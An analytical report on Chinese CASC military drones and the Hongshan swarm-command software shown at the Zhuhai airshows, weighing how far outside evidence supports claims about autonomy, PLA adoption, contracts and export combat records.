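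Third, CASC changed how it described the aircraft as a group. It presented the stealthy CH-7 partly as a scout that finds targets for long-range weapons. The solar-powered CHT-7, shown only as a model, is supposed to stay airborne for months, replace lost communications links and photograph the results of missile strikes. In *连续飞数月的彩虹-T7、歼-20的忠诚僚机、“机器狼”…凤凰记者解密珠海航展精彩看点* (2026), Phoenix TV called the unmanned displays the largest at any Zhuhai show and said that the contest had moved from individual weapons to whole systems.

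### Hongshan

Feihong's product for running such a system is mission software called Hongshan, for which Feihong's parent company reported upgrades for 2024. Liang's account of the 2026 version draws on China Space News, the space industry's own newspaper. Hongshan is supposed to connect drones, ground vehicles and boats, including those of other manufacturers, through common interfaces and data formats. It takes in the mission's aims, information about the surroundings and models of what each vehicle can do.

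Feihong claims that Hongshan supports a complete cycle of four steps. Liang does not describe the methods, but a search for a mobile enemy radar illustrates what each step would involve:

1. **Fusing reconnaissance.** One drone detects the radar's signals and another photographs a truck nearby. The software has to work out whether they have found the same object, and then place it on a shared map.
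2. **Simulating the battlefield.** The software builds a digital version of the terrain, the radar and its defences, and tries out possible attacks. The capability models matter here, because a plan fails if a drone lacks the range or the weapon for its part.
3. **Generating a strike plan.** AI assigns vehicles, routes, weapons and times. Its output at this point is a plan, which someone or something must still approve and carry out.
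4. **Assessing the effects.** The software compares the situation before and after the attack and judges whether the radar still works. If it does, the cycle starts again with the new information.

The last step in Feihong's version is ambiguous because "operational effectiveness" could mean either the damage from a real strike or a plan's score in a simulation. Judging a real strike is much harder, since smoke, decoys and missing images can mislead the software. Feihong also says that Hongshan matches its international counterparts and surpasses them in certain areas, but Liang's report doesn't identify the counterparts or the areas.

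Competing companies make similar claims to those made for Hongshan. AVIC says its "Kongming" system can perceive a battlefield, combine intelligence and quickly devise tactics for the Yunying drones, and CASIC advertises an intelligent unmanned system that covers reconnaissance, control, strike and assessment. The four-step cycle is therefore a common sales pitch in the Chinese arms industry, and Hongshan would stand out by how well it performs each step.

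### The demonstrations of 2024 and 2026

For the 2024 show, Feihong planned to have staff in Zhuhai command a group of FH-95s at a base in Inner Mongolia, 2,600 kilometres away, while visitors watched by video link. The scenario was area denial, or keeping an enemy out of a region. Global Times also obtained a training video that covered every stage from planning to damage assessment, including penetration, targeting and strikes. The newspaper described several aircraft lining up in formation and manoeuvring after receiving the command. It published this before the show opened, so its report does not cover how the demonstration went.

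Liang's later, narrower summary says that Hongshan's 2024 debut focused on coordinated swarm flights. Formation flying requires drones to keep their spacing and follow a shared plan. Finding and attacking targets together requires much more, and the promotional video is weak evidence that Feihong's drones could do it. The OECD, which tracks harmful and potentially harmful uses of AI, classed the display as an "AI hazard" in its entry *Chinese Firm Showcases AI-Driven Autonomous Combat Drone Swarms* (2024). The entry is based on news coverage and provides no independent test of the claim.

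For 2026 Feihong again planned a command centre at the show linked to Inner Mongolia, this time to a space-industry base in Damao Banner, also about 2,600 kilometres away. The software's claimed scope was wider than before. The new version was to coordinate different types of vehicle, defend against enemy drones as well as send out its own, and let the vehicles form groups by themselves and adjust as conditions changed.

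However, Liang writes that the system would complete the whole operation through "closed-loop simulation", and names no aircraft that would fly in Inner Mongolia. The commands sent across China could be real while some or all of the battle was simulated. If so, Feihong's 2026 demonstration would cover more functions than its 2024 one but might involve less flying.

### What the satellite delay explains

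The military commentator Song Zhongping told Liang that the remote end of such a network must make some decisions itself to compensate for the delay in satellite transmission. If the link uses a geostationary satellite, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, a command from Zhuhai must travel at least 71,600 kilometres up and back down, which takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The reply takes another quarter of a second.

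A drone flying at 100 metres a second covers 50 metres in that half-second. If two drones are 30 metres apart and one swerves, a controller in Zhuhai cannot react in time to prevent a collision, even without the time needed to process video and decide, so the drones must handle spacing and avoidance themselves. Almost all of this delay comes from the trip into orbit, since a signal through 2,600 kilometres of optical fibre would arrive in little more than a hundredth of a second. Satellites in low orbits would also reduce the delay greatly. Feihong promises low latency, but Liang does not say which orbit it uses.

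Song's argument is sound for fast flight control, but not for every decision. An officer deciding whether to attack a radar can easily wait half a second. The stronger military reason for letting drones attack without permission is that an enemy may jam the link altogether, so that no officer can answer.

### Who approves an attack

The claims about autonomy cover quite different functions, and the evidence for them differs too.

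| Exhibit | Function claimed | Who claims it | How it was shown | Human approval of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FH-901 | Diving onto a tank | CASC, in a video | Filmed strike | Not mentioned |
| FH-95 group, 2024 | Coordinated flight, reconnaissance and strike | Feihong | Training video; live flight planned | Staff command the group; approval of each strike not mentioned |
| FH-97A, 2026 | "Strong autonomy", function not named | State radio | Real aircraft on display | Not mentioned by state radio; the Global Times column expects a pilot to direct drones |
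| Hongshan, 2026 | Planning strikes and forming groups | Feihong | Live command link and simulation planned | Not mentioned |

The weapons may still need human approval to attack, even where it isn't mentioned. Feihong's staff were to issue commands from Zhuhai at both shows, and a commander could easily accept or reject the strike plans that a system writes. Another exhibit in 2026 shows how loosely Chinese firms use the word "autonomous". *无人装备成为中国航展“明星展品”* (Zheng Tianran, 2026) describes an "autonomous" unmanned platoon in which a dozen or so people control more than a hundred air and ground vehicles from consoles.

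Approval can also become a formality. If Hongshan produced plans for dozens of vehicles within seconds, a commander could not check every target and route without losing the speed that Feihong advertises. Whether a human controls the attack would then depend on what the commander sees, how long the software waits for an answer, and what the drones do if none comes. Neither Liang nor Global Times reports these details.

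## How far outside evidence bears out the claims

CASC first showed the CH-7, a stealth drone from its aerodynamics academy, at Zhuhai in 2018. Shi Wen, chief designer of the Rainbow family, said at the unveiling that the drone would "scout, and strike the target when necessary", according to TWZ's *China’s Stealthy CH-7 Flying Wing Drone Has Flown* (2025). Shephard Media's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft*, an AFP report from the show, reported that CASC planned the first flight for late 2019. The first known photograph of what appears to be a CH-7 in flight came out on November 11, 2025, about six years after the planned date.

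| Date | Role that CASC or state media described | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 show | Stealth combat drone | Full-scale mock-up, 22-metre wingspan |
| 2022 show | Displayed with air-to-ground weapons | Model of a redesigned aircraft, 26-metre wingspan |
| 2024 show | Surveillance, early warning and jamming | Mock-up, again beside air-to-ground weapons; official film of a prototype taxiing |
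| December 2025 | Observation | Official film of a prototype flying |
| 2026 show | "Combat drone" for reconnaissance, with weapons to come "eventually" | Full-size aircraft; wingspan of 27.3 metres, according to state media |

### Why the CH-7 changed

Global Times' *CH-7, a peer competitor to US-made RQ-180* (2024) quotes Cao Ran of Aerospace CH UAV, the drone's maker, as saying that changes in warfare and in clients' demands had turned the CH-7 from a strategic strike drone into a tactical one. It would be the "eyes" of bombers and fighters, finding warships for them to attack from a distance.

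Cao also said that the drone had become smaller, lighter and cheap enough to lose. The published figures only partly support this. *China’s Largest Publicly Disclosed Stealth Flying Wing Showcased At Zhuhai Airshow* (Trevithick, 2026) gives a maximum takeoff weight of ten tons for the 2022 version and eight for the current one, but the wingspan has grown with each redesign. Long wings suit long flights at high altitude, so the shape fits a surveillance role. Cao's account may well be true, but a company whose aircraft was then five years late might say the same if a strike design had proved too difficult or found no buyer.

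Chinese state media made the CH-7 programme sound further along than it was. Kadidal's *China completing development of CH-7 stealth UCAV* relayed a Global Times report that the drone "has completed tests" and that its development would finish in 2024. CASC did not announce a first flight until December 15, 2025, and then said only that it had happened "recently", according to Kadidal's *China's CH-7 stealth UAV conducts maiden flight*. TWZ says the official film may have been about a year old. Either CASC flew the drone well before announcing it, or the "completed" tests took place on the ground.

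The flight tested whether the drone could taxi, take off, land and follow a set path automatically, according to The Aviationist's *China's CH-7 Flying Wing Drone Conducts First Flight* (2025). These are real forms of autonomy, but none involves choosing a target. The film showed little sign of large weapons bays. TWZ noticed what might be long, slender bays with room only for small weapons, and judged a strike role somewhat unlikely for now.

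In December 2026, Zhao called the CH-7 a combat drone and reported that the academy was bringing a full-scale "operational" unit to Zhuhai. Wen Xi, a CASC engineer quoted in the same article, described an aircraft that slips into defended airspace, finds valuable targets with radar and electronic reconnaissance, and passes their positions to long-range weapons. So the CH-7's role had probably not changed again. CASC and the press seem to use "combat drone" for any aircraft that helps with an attack. Trevithick could not confirm that the aircraft on display can fly, and nobody outside the programme knows how many CASC has built.

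To turn a mock-up into a weapon, the maker has to fly a prototype, fit and test its sensors and weapons, and produce the aircraft in quantity, and a military unit has to learn to use it. In eight years the CH-7 has publicly reached flight testing and, by the academy's account, some refinement after it. The GJ-11, a stealth drone that CASC does not make, is much further along. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reports that China has publicized the GJ-11's first live-fire strike and its flights with J-16 and J-20 fighters.

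### Which CASC drones the PLA uses

Defense One (2025) lists the Rainbow drones among those the PLA uses. In early 2017, by contrast, Kania saw no sign that the PLA had bought the models CASC was exporting. But the Rainbow family ranges from small hand-launched scouts to the CH-7, so the PLA's use of the family is weak evidence that it uses any particular model.

Wood and Kite's *China's UAS Revolution Advances From Prototype to Practical Application*, published by the US Army's Transformation and Training Command in December 2025, surveys Chinese drones and what they would mean for American troops in a large war. It treats two CASC products, the CH-901 one-way attack drone and the FH-95, as tools the PLA could use now. It classes the FH-97 and the CH-9 as prototypes.

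The American military paper's endnotes support this less firmly than its text suggests. For the CH-901, it cites a website that advertises Chinese drones to buyers and a think-tank study of a war over Taiwan. For swarm tests of the FH-95, it cites an army summary of a 2024 demonstration video. Feihong promoted that drone with a video at Zhuhai the same year. The paper's range and endurance figures for the CH-9 are the academy's own, taken from a trade website. The paper can therefore look like independent confirmation of a claim that began as CASC's advertising.

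The drones that Wood and Kite describe in PLA exercises come from makers other than CASC. They include the TB-001, which flew in a 2024 exercise around Taiwan, and the ASN-206, which relayed target data to attack helicopters during training.

The CH-9 lookalike that the air force showed in 2024 could be CASC's most important domestic sale, if CASC made it. Kadidal thought it might replace older Wing Loong drones, which AVIC makes. The air force put its own markings on the aircraft but gave no designation. Later accounts do not connect it to the CH-9. Wood and Kite still called the CH-9 a prototype a year afterwards, and Zhao called the CH-9 a flagship export model in December 2026. The resemblance is still the main evidence, and Chinese drones of this class look much alike.

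Feihong's FH-97A has also moved closer to service. Newdick (2026), in *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft*, describes photographs of it taking off from a runway and others from Zhuhai that show air force insignia on the fuselage. Newdick writes that the air force may be evaluating the drone if the markings are authentic, but an evaluation can still end without an order.

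### What the contract notices add

A contract is better evidence of PLA demand than an exhibit because a buyer has committed money. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched for keywords, had a language model check each notice against a definition, and settled disagreements by hand. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary's website named that parent.

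China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, the most of any state firm. McFaul and colleagues name CASC next, in a group of firms that each won at least 26. If they list firms by number of contracts, CASC won between 26 and 90, or roughly 1 to 3% of the total. CASC was thus a leading supplier in a very fragmented market, where 1,560 organizations won at least one contract.

Both of CASC's drone makers appear in the data. The Rainbow business won four contracts, including one for a ground-control simulator and one for a way to measure how well a sensor payload performs on the CH-4. Feihong won six, including one for a simulator for several types of small drone and one for a "micro and small UAV system". The CH-4 is best known as an export model, but Rainbow's contract for it suggests that someone in the Chinese military system was considering the aircraft as a sensor platform, though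 not necessarily that the PLA flies it.

These awards are weak evidence of military AI. McFaul and colleagues count any notice that "may involve" AI-enabled systems or hardware able to carry them, and "unmanned" is one of their search terms, so a simulator for training drone pilots can qualify even if the drone has no AI. The contracts are also small. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which would pay for software, studies and simulators but not for a fleet of large drones.

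McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified purchases and say they almost certainly underestimate what the PLA buys. CASC's largest military projects would probably be among the missing ones. The data are more useful for studying competition. Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state firms or research institutions. The PLA can evidently buy some of its AI directly from such companies, although military-civil fusion might seem to require CASC as an intermediary.

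*China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years and finds that the PLA sought decision-support systems, better sensors and algorithms that combine data from many sources. Feihong advertises much the same functions for Hongshan, so the demand for such software is real. But a request describes something the buyer does not yet have, so the study provides no evidence on whether Hongshan would meet the need.

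### Exports and combat

CASC's combat record is almost entirely foreign. Zhao (2024) reports in *New combat drone developed* that the academy began exporting combat drones in 2003 and has sold them to more than ten countries in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. According to the article, by late 2024 these drones had flown nearly 70,000 hours in combat and fired more than 2,000 munitions, with a hit rate of 98.2%. The article names no source for these figures, but they appear in an account based on the academy's own statements.

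The totals are plausible. Chinese media had already credited the Iraqi army with at least 260 CH-4 strikes against the Islamic State group by 2018, according to Shephard Media. The totals work out to about one munition per 35 hours of combat flying, so the drones must have been used mostly for surveillance.

The hit rate is harder to accept. It would mean that about 36 munitions out of 2,000 missed, and Zhao does not explain what counts as a hit or who counted the hits. A missile that lands where its operator aimed it could count as a hit even if it strikes the wrong building. The rate also covers only the drones that got into the air with a working weapon.

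In 2019 the US Defense Department's inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully able to carry out missions. Jordan put its own CH-4s up for sale the same year. The US military has little reason to favor a Chinese competitor, and two customers do not represent all of them. Still, the Iraqi figure is compatible with CASC's hit rate, because a drone can hit nearly everything it fires at and yet spend most of its time waiting for spare parts. Military planners may care more about how often the drone can fly than about how accurately it fires.

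The sales do not prove that foreign forces preferred CASC's technology. Experts quoted by AFP in 2018 pointed to Chinese prices and to American export restrictions, which had kept even Jordan, a US ally, from buying American drones.

This combat record is not evidence of autonomy. In a remotely piloted strike, the crew sits at a ground station and watches video sent over a radio or satellite link. Software may hold the aircraft's height and course, but a person finds the target, obtains permission and fires. With many laser-guided missiles, someone must also keep the beam on the target until impact. A hit is evidence that the camera, link, missile and crew worked, but a drone with no ability to recognize targets could achieve the same result.

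In the same 2024 article, Zhao reports the academy's claim that the CH-9 can identify targets autonomously and adjust its own route. The CH-9 was a new model at the time, so the combat figures come from older aircraft and cannot support the claim.

Feihong makes a stronger claim for the FH-97A. According to Newdick, the company says the drone can detect and engage a target on its own once a human operator has authorized it. If the operator gives that approval before the drone detects a target, the operator may be approving an area or a type of target rather than a particular aircraft. Newdick reports no test of this function.

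### Preview or exaggeration?

Some outside analysts treat the exhibits as a preview of the PLA's future forces. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow* recommends watching such shows to learn about the PLA's latest capabilities. PLA training provides some support for this view. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research centre on Chinese air and space power, judges that Chinese combat units began helping to validate methods for teaming manned and unmanned aircraft as early as 2024. CASC had exhibited a drone designed for such teaming in 2021. The institute's industry study, *Taking Flight*, also treats unmanned aircraft as a core part of China's military modernization.

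The CH-7 is the strongest reason for more caution. In early 2024 Janes still assessed that its main role would be to strike strategic targets, but by November CASC was describing it as a surveillance aircraft, as Kadidal reported in *Airshow China 2024*. Janes's analysts had drawn a reasonable conclusion from the available models and statements, and CASC then changed the aircraft's purpose.

The airshow can also make Chinese forces look weaker than they are. The Aviationist's *China's CH-7 UAV Captured Flying for the First Time* (2025) notes that the GJ-11 had probably been in service for some time before the air force released footage of it. Trevithick writes that China has never officially acknowledged its flying-wing drones that are far larger than the CH-7, and that it may be relatively open about the CH-7 because it considers the design less sensitive. CASC may display drones most freely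 when it hopes to export them.

This evidence suggests that the exhibits indicate the kinds of drone China wants more reliably than which model the PLA will buy, or when. The wingman idea went from exhibitions to PLA training within a few years, but the drone China has publicly shown flying with its fighters is the GJ-11, not CASC's FH-97A.

American military writers and Chinese state media both have reasons to present CASC's drones as formidable, and they often work from the same brochures and videos, so their agreement adds little to the evidence. Wood and Kite end their paper by recommending more counter-drone training, equipment and specialist staff for the US Army, which has good reason to assume a capable enemy when it prepares soldiers for war. Chinese state media want the drones to deter. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they claimed after the 2024 show that China's unmanned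 systems had made the United States scale back "Hellscape", its plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones in a war. The foundation found no US media reports of any such change.
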